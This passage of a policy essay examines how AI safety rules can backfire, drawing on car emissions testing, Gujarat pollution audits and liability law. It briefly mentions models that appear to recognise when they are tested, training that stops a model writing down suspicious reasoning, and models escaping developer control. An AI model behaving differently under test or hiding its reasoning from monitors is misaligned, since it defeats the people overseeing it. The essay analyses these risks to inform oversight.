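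The game assumes that the downstream company can never make the model less safe. But an earlier version of the paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), notes that adapting a model to improve its performance can damage its safeguards, especially when its weights are open. The downstream company might then partly undo the upstream developer's safety work, which would strengthen the case for regulating the downstream company.

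No one has measured this kind of backfiring in AI, so Laufer and colleagues use examples from other industries. Investigations of fatal crashes involving Amazon's delivery contractors found that Amazon had put the contractors under strict financial and managerial pressure. Amazon maintains that the contractors are responsible. Contracts that pass legal damages down a supply chain can have a similar effect. In California, ride-hailing and delivery platforms spent record amounts on a ballot measure that gave drivers modest minimum benefits but kept them classified as independent contractors. These examples show that a large company can benefit when duties fall on its smaller partners, but they don't confirm the theorem's prediction that a weak rule can make the large company reduce its own safety work.

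### When customers pay little for safety

The range of harmful safety floors depends on how much safety the market already provides. With equal costs and an equal split, it runs from 0.375 × r to 0.5 × r, so it narrows as customers pay less. If r is 0.1 instead of 1, unregulated safety is 0.05 and the harmful floors lie between 0.0375 and 0.05. A regulator would have to set a very low floor to land in that range, and there would be very little safety to lose.

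A floor that did harm in the first example can then help a lot. Suppose customers pay 0.1 for a unit of safety and 1 for a unit of performance, with the same costs as before and no interaction between the two. A floor of 0.40 on the downstream company alone raises safety from 0.05 to 0.40. The upstream developer again contributes no safety work, but it contributed only 0.025 without the floor. The downstream company can afford the additional safety work with its earnings from performance.

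Customers will often pay for safety that protects them. A hospital wants accurate summaries and would probably pay more for a product with fewer errors. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to attack a power station. The finding that regulation can backfire is therefore most relevant to product quality and least relevant to harms to outsiders, which the market does little to prevent even without regulation.

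But companies also invest in safety to protect their reputations, keep their staff or avoid stricter laws later. If model developers and application companies invest jointly for these reasons, a rule that applies only to application companies can let developers leave the safety work to them. The resulting loss of safety can then be larger than application companies' willingness to pay would suggest. Nobody has estimated how much of AI developers' safety spending depends on these motives.

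### The division of duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates both levels, unlike the downstream-only rule in the example, but its duties don't amount to one safety floor for each level.

A company might build a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model that the Act does not class as carrying systemic risk. Once the high-risk duties begin, that company will have to meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight, while the model's developer will mostly have to supply information. For the risk that the tool treats applicants unfairly, this is close to a minimum standard for the downstream company alone. In the theoretical model, such a standard would backfire only if it were no stricter than what the two companies would have achieved anyway. A stricter standard would make the tool fairer, but the tool's maker would bear most of the cost.

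The upstream developer's documents could reduce free-riding even though they set no minimum level of safety. A company that can see how a supplier tested its model can choose a more careful supplier. Competition between developers protects safety only if customers can tell which developers are more careful, so the quality of this information may matter as much as an additional test.

Large upstream developers also have reasons not to cut safety work in response to a European rule on one kind of product. Many sell their own chatbots to the public, and no downstream company will make up for safety work missing from those products. They also sell the same model to customers in other countries and industries. Work that benefits all these customers would remain profitable even if recruitment companies had to duplicate it. Any cuts would probably affect specialised work, such as testing how the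 model assesses job applications.

The duties begin in a fairly favourable order. The upstream duties already apply, while lawmakers have agreed to delay key high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028, according to Holistic AI (2026). Until then, regulation falls mainly on upstream developers, and backfiring does not occur in that version of the game. The delay also gives researchers time to record what developers do before their customers' duties begin. They could then compare models' safety on high-risk tasks, such as assessing job applicants, with their safety on similar tasks that the Act does not regulate. If upstream developers free-ride, safety should improve more slowly on the high-risk tasks after their customers' duties begin.

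Colorado's AI law could have provided an American test, but Holistic AI reports that the state repealed and re-enacted it before it had fully taken effect. The law was one of the frameworks Laufer and colleagues had in mind when they distinguished between developers and the companies that use their systems.

### Regulating uses alone

US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills covered subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. A law on deepfakes can target the people who make or publish them, while a law on rogue systems usually has to reach the company that trains the model.

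Some critics want lawmakers to focus on how AI is used. City Journal's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) disputes the RAISE Act's premise that models are the key leverage point for safety. The computer scientist Ion Stoica similarly opposes regulating AI based on its capabilities in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026). The best argument for this position is that the same model can summarise a medical record or write a fraudulent email, and its developer cannot foresee every use. Regulating uses also avoids restricting harmless ones.

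Stoica's comparison with people is less convincing. Governments restrict explosives and dangerous pathogens before anyone misuses them, because acting after a crime would be too late. Whether an AI model should be restricted the same way depends on its abilities and how easily someone could misuse them.

In Laufer's game, regulating uses alone means setting the upstream floor at zero. This can still raise safety if the downstream floor is high enough, so the theorem does not rule out the approach. But it works badly when downstream companies are poorly placed to do safety work. Suppose this work costs the downstream company in the example four times as much as before, perhaps because it cannot inspect the model's training. Unregulated safety is then about 0.31, and the harmful range starts at about 0.19. A downstream floor near the bottom of that range would reduce safety by almost 40%, compared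 with 25% when both companies are equally good at the work.

Rules on uses also miss harm that occurs before a downstream company is involved, as in the Hugging Face incident. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes similar attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States, and cites a report that developers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong. Many of these may have been minor, but a law regulating only hospitals, employers and other users of AI would not have applied to any of them.

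Many safety problems need work from both the model developer and the application company. A model developer can test whether its model gives dangerous medical advice in general, and an application company can check whether its product misreads a particular hospital's records. A regulator could require both tests without making either company responsible for the other's. This would resemble the two floors in the favourable case, although no regulator could calculate the right levels as precisely as one can in the game.

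### Weak rules as a first step

Laufer and colleagues call a safety floor "weak" if it is no higher than the safety level the companies would reach anyway. In political debate, a weak rule is any rule that demands little of companies. Many of these rules set no safety floor, so the backfiring result does not apply to them directly.

Michael Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, supports weak regulations even though he wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. He expects weak regulations to do little to prevent extinction directly, but thinks they can prepare the way for stronger ones. For example, a government that wants to restrict dangerous training runs first needs to know which companies can carry them out. Setting up a standards body settles in advance who will oversee developers. Whistleblower protections and incident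 reports can reveal frightening behaviour while there is still time to act.

Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* argues more broadly that governments should have as many options as possible before AI transforms society. Technology often advances faster than legislators can respond, so a government that waits until it is certain may lack the staff and information it needs. In Laufer's game, the regulator already knows everyone's costs and revenue. A real regulator without that information could easily set a harmful floor by mistake, and reporting duties would help it avoid doing so.

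These benefits depend on how the rules are written and interpreted. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the Act's reporting duty has important limits, and that incidents like the one at Hugging Face could go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty in light of its purpose. Dickens also worries that requiring companies to publish and follow a safety framework could lead them to write one with no real commitments. That would also be a form of backfiring, since a company that had made demanding promises would weaken them once they became binding.

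Whether weak laws lead to strong ones is uncertain. Dickens found examples both ways, and where a strong law did follow, growing public concern might have caused both the weak law and the strong one. The most rigorous research he found was a 1983 review of experiments on whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed, and sometimes people became less likely to agree. The experiments also concerned individuals, who may behave quite differently from legislatures.

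A weak law can also use up the political will for a better one, because opponents of the better one can say the government has already dealt with the problem. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) argues that weak regulation is as bad as none. In the worked example, this is true of floors below 0.375, which change nothing. The claim is less convincing for rules that produce information, since a regulator can use an incident report later even if it changes nobody's behaviour today. Dickens adds that supporting a weak bill does little harm when no stronger bill is competing with it, but that advocates should generally spend their limited time on stronger rules.

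The US executive order of June 2026 shows how hard it is to test these claims. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observed that the order built much of the structure a mandatory system would need, despite its disclaimer about licensing. The government imposed the licence requirement for Anthropic's models within days of the order, but used existing export control powers to do so and could have done the same without it.

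## Evaluations: effort moves to what is tested

Safety work can shift inside a company as well as between companies. Current AI laws rely heavily on evaluations, and no evaluation covers every way a model could cause harm. A developer with a limited safety budget therefore has a reason to spend it on work that will improve its evaluation results.

### The multitask problem

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the standard account of this problem. They considered employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for a measured task makes employees work harder at it, partly by taking time from their other tasks. A teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may stop teaching what the test leaves out. In their model, an employer can therefore do better by paying a fixed wage, even if it has a good objective measure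 and its employees respond strongly to bonuses.

Suppose an AI developer employs ten safety researchers, and the government tests for only one of two equally serious risks. The first researchers to work on either risk find the worst faults, so n researchers working on one risk prevent 10 × √n units of harm. If the developer cares equally about both risks, it puts five people on each and prevents 44.7 units in total.

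Now the government starts publishing its test results, which makes preventing a unit of the tested harm worth three times as much to the developer as preventing a unit of the other. With x researchers on the tested risk and y on the other, the developer wants to maximize 3√x + √y, so it puts nine people on the tested risk and one on the other. They prevent 30 units of the tested harm, up from 22.4, but only 10 units of the other. The government sees a 34% improvement, while the total harm prevented falls 11%, to 40 units.

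A weaker reward for tested work does much less damage. If tested work is worth only one and a half times as much as untested work, about three of the ten people stay on the untested risk and the total harm prevented falls by 2%. The developer may also hire more people. If nine-tenths of the staff work on the tested risk, a team of 12.5 would prevent as much harm as the original ten did, and a larger team would prevent more.

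The result also depends on how the developer divided its staff before the test. Customers pay little to prevent harm to strangers, so without a test the developer might have one person working on cyberattack risks and nine on faults that customers notice. A test for cyberattack abilities that led to an even split would raise the total from 40 units to 44.7. Rewarding one kind of work can also improve the other, for example when a monitoring tool built for the tested risk catches other problems too.

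### European cars in the laboratory and on the road

Companies can also raise a score without improving the product. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. No manufacturer met the limit at the time, and if their cars had stayed the same, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per vehicle. Several countries also began to base car taxes on emissions. Both the limit and the taxes relied on a laboratory test in which a driver takes a car through a fixed series of speeds on rollers.

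Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the laboratory results with fuel purchases by 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands, most of whom drove company cars. The oldest models used about 12% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, and models released in 2014 used almost 55% more. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement since the rules began was false.

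The gap grew at every large manufacturer and in every version of the analysis, including those that controlled for season, car model and distance driven. The EU phased in the limit gradually and all manufacturers faced similar pressure, so the study had no unregulated group for comparison. The main evidence that the rules caused the increase is therefore its timing.

Car manufacturers improved their test results in many ways, including removing side mirrors and roof racks, taping over seams in the bodywork and overinflating the tyres. European law did not expressly forbid such changes, while American law specified the test vehicle in much more detail. Manufacturers also funded the independent facilities that ran the tests.

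Car buyers may have benefited when manufacturers gamed the test, because gaming it cost less than building more efficient cars and so kept prices down. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers gained more from the lower prices than they lost by choosing cars on false information. The harm fell on everyone affected by the extra emissions, so customers are unlikely to police a test that protects other people. Competitors may not police it either, because the emissions rule roughly tripled what one manufacturer could gain by gaming the test while the others stayed honest.

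From 2017 the EU phased in a more realistic test. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) found that this greatly narrowed the gap between official and real-world CO2 values. In drivers' own records, the gap fell from about 37% for cars registered in 2016 to 11 or 12% for those registered from 2021 to 2023, excluding plug-in hybrids. Meters inside the cars showed a larger gap, which rose from 18% to 19% over those three years.

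Plug-in hybrids did far worse, emitting about five times as much on the road in 2023 as their official figures implied, mainly because the test assumes that people drive them on electricity much more than they do. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* puts the 2024 figure even higher. T&E campaigns for cleaner transport, but the data come from the EU. A test that assumes the wrong kind of use can produce a gap like this without any cheating, and it gives manufacturers a reason to sell more of the cars whose emissions it understates.

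### Toxic waste under California's carbon market

California's carbon market shows effort moving from one environmental goal to another. In *Robbing Peter to Pay Paul*, Lee and Kaul (2025) studied toxic emissions from the factories the market covered. According to their summary for the Cato Institute, they compared these factories with similar ones in other states, using data on 1,100 large sites from 2010 to 2018. They found that in the five years after the market began, toxic emissions at the Californian factories were 26 to 42% higher than they would otherwise have been.

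Treating toxic waste produces greenhouse gases. Much of this treatment had been voluntary, and factories did less of it once having to pay for those gases made it more expensive. The factories that cut greenhouse gases from waste treatment the most also had the largest increases in toxic emissions.

The increases were smaller at factories that the federal environmental regulator had recently penalised for toxic emissions, and larger for the least harmful chemicals, which attract less scrutiny. Factories that had redesigned their processes to reduce the toxic waste they produced had the smallest increases. Lee and Kaul conclude that companies chose where to cut back.

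Hernandez-Cortes and Meng, however, estimate that the same market reduced fine particles and nitrogen oxides as well as greenhouse gases, by 3 to 9% a year between 2012 and 2017. Burning less fuel reduces all of these, so meeting the regulated goal also helped meet the unregulated ones. Toxic waste is different because treating it uses energy.

Research on exposure to toxic air pollution is harder to reconcile with Lee and Kaul's result. *California's GHG Cap-and-Trade Program* (2024) found that both white and minority residents had a better distribution of exposure with the carbon market than without it. Exposure depends on where chemicals go as well as how much is released. If the increases were mostly in less harmful chemicals, they might also have done little damage to health. The evidence that companies cut back on waste treatment is therefore stronger than the evidence that Californians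 were worse off overall.

### Auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers some of the best evidence on how to make evaluators more honest. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit an audit every year. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify firms that filed false reports. But most plants chose and paid their own auditors, so a lenient auditor could expect more business. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost perhaps 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

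Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another system with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants and changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
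- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, with most readings just below it. When the engineers measured the same plants, 59% exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

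The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one. This suggests that the incentives, rather than the choice of firms, caused the drop in false reports.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved those for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The average fall also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

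Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Only the accuracy bonus came later. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began in the second year, which suggests that it had its own effect.

The regulator's willingness to act also mattered. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of the plants. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that the regulator took part in the research from the start, which helped turn the findings into practical recommendations.

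### Who chooses and pays an AI evaluator

AI evaluation in 2026 resembles Gujarat's old system more than its new one. Developers mostly test their own models and decide which outsiders can test them. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates pushed for mandatory outside audits in California and New York, but neither state's law includes them. Anthropic's arrangement with embedded evaluators is voluntary, so the company could end it.

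Amazon's discovery of a way around Fable's safeguards showed why it helps to have evaluators the developer did not pick. Government researchers had also tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, thought highly of them. Amazon's team tried something different, so its discovery doesn't mean the government researchers did poor work. No published study seems to have compared evaluators hired by AI developers with those assigned to them, so nobody knows whether AI evaluations have a bias like the one in Gujarat.

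Illinois's annual audits, due from 2028, will make an outside check compulsory. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that a developer that has only just qualified as large gets 90 days before the duty begins. The text of the law, from the Illinois General Assembly, allows a direct comparison with Gujarat:

| Feature | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois from 2028 |
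|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a flat rate | The developer, but pay cannot depend on the result |
| Limit on repeat business | Three years in a row | Assignment by researchers | None |
| Check on the auditor's work | Very little | Unannounced repeat of 20% of readings | No routine check |
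| Reward for accuracy | None | Bonus in the second year | None |
| What the auditor checks | Pollution against fixed limits | The same | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework |
| Who sees the report | The plant and the regulator | The same | The public and the state, with redactions |

Illinois does have some protections that Gujarat's old system lacked. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must have access to expertise in the safety of advanced models. Publication also lets outsiders criticise a weak audit.

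The ban on paying for a favourable result is of limited use, because a developer can still hire a different auditor next year if the report is harsh, and the auditor knows this. Gujarat at least made plants change auditors after three years.

The law also does little to deter auditors from filing false reports. A developer that fails to arrange an audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation, but the Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor. Checking the auditor's work afterwards could be difficult because the developer may restrict note-taking and copying for security reasons.

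The most important difference is probably what the auditors examine. In Gujarat, auditors compared each plant's pollution with limits that the plants had not set. An Illinois auditor will mainly check whether a developer has followed the law and kept the promises in its safety framework. A developer with a vague framework could pass easily, which adds to the incentive to promise little.

Illinois could adopt parts of the Gujarat design without replacing its Act. The Act already makes large developers share the cost of administering it, so lawmakers could add audit fees to that charge and let the state pay the auditors. The state could also choose the auditors and send a second team to repeat a sample of their work. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, whereas Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms. MultiState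 notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

### Testing the product that people use

An honest evaluator can still run the wrong test. The error with plug-in hybrids came from an assumption about how people would use them, and AI evaluators have to make similar assumptions. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one short conversation may behave differently when it works for hours with access to the internet and a company's files. Customers may also adapt the model or connect it to other software after the evaluation.

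A developer could exploit such differences, much as carmakers did with tape and tyre pressure. It might give evaluators a version with stricter filters than the one it sells, or train the model on questions that resemble a published test. The score would go up even if the product customers got was no safer. Some recent models also show signs of recognising when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

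Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies. A law can require evaluators to test the version that customers receive, with the same filters and tools. Evaluators can keep their questions secret and replace them regularly, although other researchers then cannot check whether the test is any good. Even with a perfect test of the public version, evaluators would learn little about an internal version without safeguards, and they would miss that version if they began testing only at release.

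### Safety work outside the test

The three state AI laws focus on extreme harm. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in particular ways, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

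This focus is well justified because developers may neglect harms that their customers do not suffer, but it leaves out much useful safety work. A developer might spend less on preventing bad medical advice or emotional dependence. It might also cut long-term research on how models form their goals, because that research may not improve test results for years.

The risk seems greatest where a rule discourages another safeguard. The Californian factories cut back on waste treatment because the carbon price made it more expensive. The closest parallel in AI would be a test that penalises a model for writing down suspicious reasoning. A developer could train the model to stop writing it down, which would improve the score but make the model harder to monitor. This is worse than taking staff away from monitoring, because hiring more people would not fix it.

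A regulator cannot test everything, but it can make neglecting the rest riskier. Factories that had recently been penalised increased their toxic emissions less than others did, even though the carbon market set no limit on those emissions. For AI, a general duty to manage serious risks could have a similar effect if a regulator enforced it occasionally. The regulator could also ask developers how they divide their safety staff between tested and untested risks. A large shift towards tested risks after a new test begins would be a warning sign, though a developer could easily hide it by relabelling some of the work.

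Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis also bears on how companies organise jobs. People who handle both measured and unmeasured work tend to favour the measured work. A developer could protect the unmeasured work by giving it to a separate team whose budget and promotions do not depend on test scores.

### Unannounced tests, incident data and checks after release

Unannounced tests are a good way to catch special preparation. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance even under the new system, so a plant could run its pollution controls harder that day, but the engineers came without warning. An AI regulator can similarly open an ordinary account and test the model as a customer would. If the results differ from those the developer reported, the regulator knows which ones to investigate.

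Repeating a test does not correct a fault in the test. If two teams make the same wrong assumption about how people use a model, they will agree and both be wrong.

Data from actual use can expose a wrong assumption. Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry a device that records distance and fuel or electricity use, according to the European Environment Agency. The European Commission must use this data to check that laboratory results remain realistic. Under EU law, it must also assess whether to adjust each manufacturer's emissions performance from 2030 to stop the gap between laboratory and real-world results from growing. If it makes that adjustment, manufacturers will gain less by doing well only in the laboratory.

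AI regulators will find it harder to copy this for the worst risks. Every car uses energy on every trip, so the meters soon give a reliable average. Catastrophes are rare, so a clean record over a year or two is weak evidence of safety. If a type of model had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it would still have a 60% chance of going ten years without one.

Near misses happen more often and give regulators more information, but Illinois requires developers to report few of them. The state will accept incident reports from the public as well as developers, which could help with harm that outsiders can see but will not help much with a failed experiment inside a laboratory. Frequent, less serious problems, such as wrong medical advice, suit the European approach better, because a regulator could compare error rates in use with those in the original evaluation.

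Checks after release can also catch later changes, such as updates to the model and customer uses that nobody planned for. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can add a safeguard or withdraw it within hours. If the developer has published the weights, later checks can still lead to warnings, but the developer cannot recall the copies. For a model that could do irreversible damage on its first day, only a check before release, or before internal use, comes early enough.

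### What imperfect tests can still achieve

Supporters of evaluations can reply that a flawed test is better than none, because regulators learn something from the test and companies may improve to avoid failing it. The car data partly support this argument. Even as manufacturers gamed the test, average fuel use on the road fell from 6.5 litres per 100 kilometres for models released in 2008 to 5.9 for those released in 2014. Some of that drop would probably have happened without the rules.

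Díaz and colleagues found that between 2018 and 2023, official emissions from new cars fell by 28%, while estimated emissions on the road fell by 15%. Nearly all the improvement on the road came from electric cars. Among cars with combustion engines, including hybrids, official emissions fell by 16% and estimated road emissions by only 1%. The rules may still have encouraged manufacturers to sell electric cars, whose lower exhaust emissions don't depend on how the test is run.

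The Gujarat study provides better evidence because it had a comparison group. Under the new audits, auditors still reported 39% of plants in the treatment group as just below the limit for particles, while the engineers found only 14% in that range. Pollution fell anyway, so an evaluation can evidently change what companies do even when some reports are false.

In one recent AI example, a test led Anthropic to add a filter to Fable to block the Amazon technique. The filter also refused harmless requests more often, which made the model worse in a way the test had not measured. Nobody has shown that evaluations have made AI models safer overall. Showing this would require a measure of safety that developers had not been working towards.

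A test can also be too unreliable to use. Gujarat's regulator trusted the old audits so little that its staff reviewed them mostly as a formality, and almost nobody acted on the reports plants were paying for. If Illinois had a second team repeat part of each audit and published how often the two teams disagreed, readers would at least know how much to trust a clean report.

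## Liability: risk moves to companies that cannot pay

A regulator who relies on evaluations has to decide in advance what to test. Liability leaves that decision to the company. A developer that must pay for any harm its model causes has a reason to look for faults that no regulator thought of. But a court cannot collect more than a company owns, so a dangerous activity costs less for a company with few assets.

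### What a company with few assets ignores

Suppose a company has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. A $2 million safeguard would halve the chance and prevent $5 million in expected harm. A company that could pay the whole billion would buy it, because its expected damages would fall by $5 million. A company with $10 million in assets would not, because it can lose only what it has. Its expected payment is at most $100,000, so the safeguard would save it at most $50,000.

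| Company's assets | Expected payment | Most it would spend to halve the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| $100 million | $1 million | $500,000 |
| $400 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million |

A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a company takes too little care, as in the example, and also takes on work whose expected harm exceeds its benefit. If the activity earns the small company $1 million, it will go ahead even though the expected harm is $10 million.

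The problem is milder if the company is liable only for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Suppose a different safeguard also halves the risk but costs $80,000. Under strict liability, which applies however careful the company was, the safeguard saves the small company only $50,000, so it isn't worth buying. Under a negligence rule, it can save the full $100,000, because a careful company owes nothing. The $2 million safeguard is still too expensive under either rule. A negligence rule also requires courts to decide what counts as reasonable care, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months.

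Voluntary insurance doesn't solve the problem, because a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. In the example, full cover would cost about $10 million, and 99% of that premium would pay for losses that otherwise fall on other people.

### Small firms in dangerous industries

In 1973 the American company Allied Chemical handed its production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm that two former Allied employees owned and ran. The firm's plant contaminated its workplace and the nearby James River. Alberini and Austin (1999) report in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* that the federal environmental regulator fined the firm $3.8 million when it was worth $32, and the firm never paid the fine.

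Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same pattern across the American economy. They studied industries in which workers may fall ill decades after exposure to a dangerous substance. A small firm can close before anyone is able to sue it, so a large company can reduce its future damages by leaving the hazardous step of production to a smaller one. Using data from 1967 to 1980, when American liability law was changing quickly, they linked greater liability to more small firms entering hazardous industries.

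That link has another possible explanation. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, modelled an industry in which every firm can pay its damages in full. If harm rises faster than output, liability makes large-scale production more expensive, and firms shrink. If the cheapest size for a firm falls from 10 units of output to 5, there is room for more firms unless total demand falls by at least half. In Hamilton's model, these smaller firms are also safer than firms were before. A rise in the number of small firms therefore doesn't by itself show that any firm is escaping liability.

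Pollution records offer a more direct test, because many states made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up contaminated sites. In the published version of their study, Alberini and Austin (2002) found that strict liability made toxic releases less frequent and less severe. But in those states, smaller firms were associated with more releases, which suggests they may have specialised in riskier work, though their number had not necessarily grown. Some risk may have moved to firms that could not pay, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

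Some companies grow when they face new liability. Gormley and Matsa (2011), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, studied 2,209 firms whose workers had probably been exposed to a chemical that the US government later listed as a likely cause of cancer. Within a few years these firms were about 10% larger than similar firms, and the growth was concentrated among those closest to bankruptcy. Many bought large, unrelated businesses that produced a lot of cash. When buyers announced these deals, their share prices tended to fall, so managers may have been protecting their own jobs. Instead of growing, firms under stronger pressure from shareholders paid them more money, which leaves less for future victims.

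This result is compatible with the 1990 result. Gormley and Matsa point out that a company cannot escape liability for past exposure by selling the factory. So it has to find a way to survive those claims, whereas it can still choose where to put a new hazard.

### Weaker liability for parent companies

The best evidence on subsidiaries comes from a 1998 US Supreme Court decision, United States v. Bestfoods. American law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, and the bill can exceed everything a subsidiary owns. Before then, courts in some parts of the country made a parent company pay if it controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. The Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself.

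In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared plants in the places where parent companies gained protection with plants where courts already used a narrow rule. Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9% at the first group. According to the fuller working paper, this figure covers pollution of the ground, such as waste in landfills, over the following five years. Akey and Appel also compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals, which makes other explanations less likely.

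The plants made 15 to 17% fewer changes to equipment and production processes that would have reduced pollution. Higher production does not explain the extra pollution, since neither output nor employment changed noticeably. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries in poor financial health, where the parent's protection from liability was most likely to matter.

No activity had to move for this to happen. The subsidiaries and their plants already existed, and the ruling only changed how much their parent companies could lose, so a study that counted new subsidiaries would have missed the effect. But most of the effort to control pollution continued after the ruling, perhaps because other environmental laws still applied.

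### Old wells and oil tankers

Companies can also sell a liability together with the asset that carries it. The owner of an oil or gas well must seal it at the end of its life, which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, NBER, 2026) tracks hundreds of thousands of American wells from 1992 to 2023. The least valuable wells tended to pass to smaller companies. Five years after a transfer, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed than idle wells that had kept the same owner. The gap was largest when the buyer was small.

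Some of these sales make economic sense, because a small company with low costs can keep a weak well running for longer. Wells sold to small firms were more likely to stay in production. But lower costs do not explain why buyers leave idle wells open.

In 1990 the United States effectively removed the limits on liability for oil spills, and shipping companies responded before the new law was in place. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) reports that Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced they would carry less oil to the United States in their own ships. One Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil until it reached them, for at least 10 cents a barrel. On a cargo of a million barrels, the trader would receive at least $100,000 for taking on the risk of a spill that could cost far more.

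The share of tankers in American trade owned by single-ship companies rose from 29.6% in 1980 to 45.5% in 1991. The law came near the end of that period, so much of the rise may have happened earlier, which weakens these figures as evidence of the law's effect.

Van 't Veld and colleagues also show why the outcome depends on the industry. If small firms can produce as cheaply and safely as large ones, liability gives them an advantage, because they can avoid paying a large claim. If large firms are much better at preventing accidents or much cheaper to run, this may outweigh the small firms' advantage. A tiny company can hardly afford to train a leading AI model, but adapting one and selling the result is much cheaper. Judgment-proof companies are therefore more likely to be applying AI than building the largest models.

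### Four routes in AI

A developer could try to avoid paying damages by putting a risky product into a separate subsidiary with little money. The subsidiary would sell, say, an AI agent that trades shares, while the parent kept the chips, the cash and the rights to the model. Nobody seems to have documented a developer doing this in 2025 or 2026, so this is only a prediction. Gormley and Matsa note that American courts may still hold a parent responsible if it gave a subsidiary too little money to pay foreseeable damages.

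Claimants try to hold larger companies liable even when no parent company is involved. In 2024 the mother of a Florida teenager who had died by suicide sued the chatbot start-up Character.AI and Google, which had hired the start-up's founders and licensed its technology. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case did not establish how far a technology company is liable for harm caused by a start-up it works with.

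Contracts already make some customers bear damages. Under OpenAI's standard business terms in 2025, customers had to cover claims against OpenAI that arose from their own applications, while OpenAI covered claims that its service infringed copyright. Such a promise to cover another company's damages, called an indemnity, doesn't stop a victim from suing the developer if the law allows it. If a victim wins $100 million from the developer and the customer that promised to cover it has only $5 million, the developer recovers at most $5 million and bears the rest. Contracts therefore move a large loss to a small company only if courts decide that the developer was not liable. Nobody has measured whether developers take less care because of these terms.

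Insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with such exclusions. From January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them an optional exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies. Some specialist insurers sell separate cover for AI faults. It is unclear how many companies now operate without cover.

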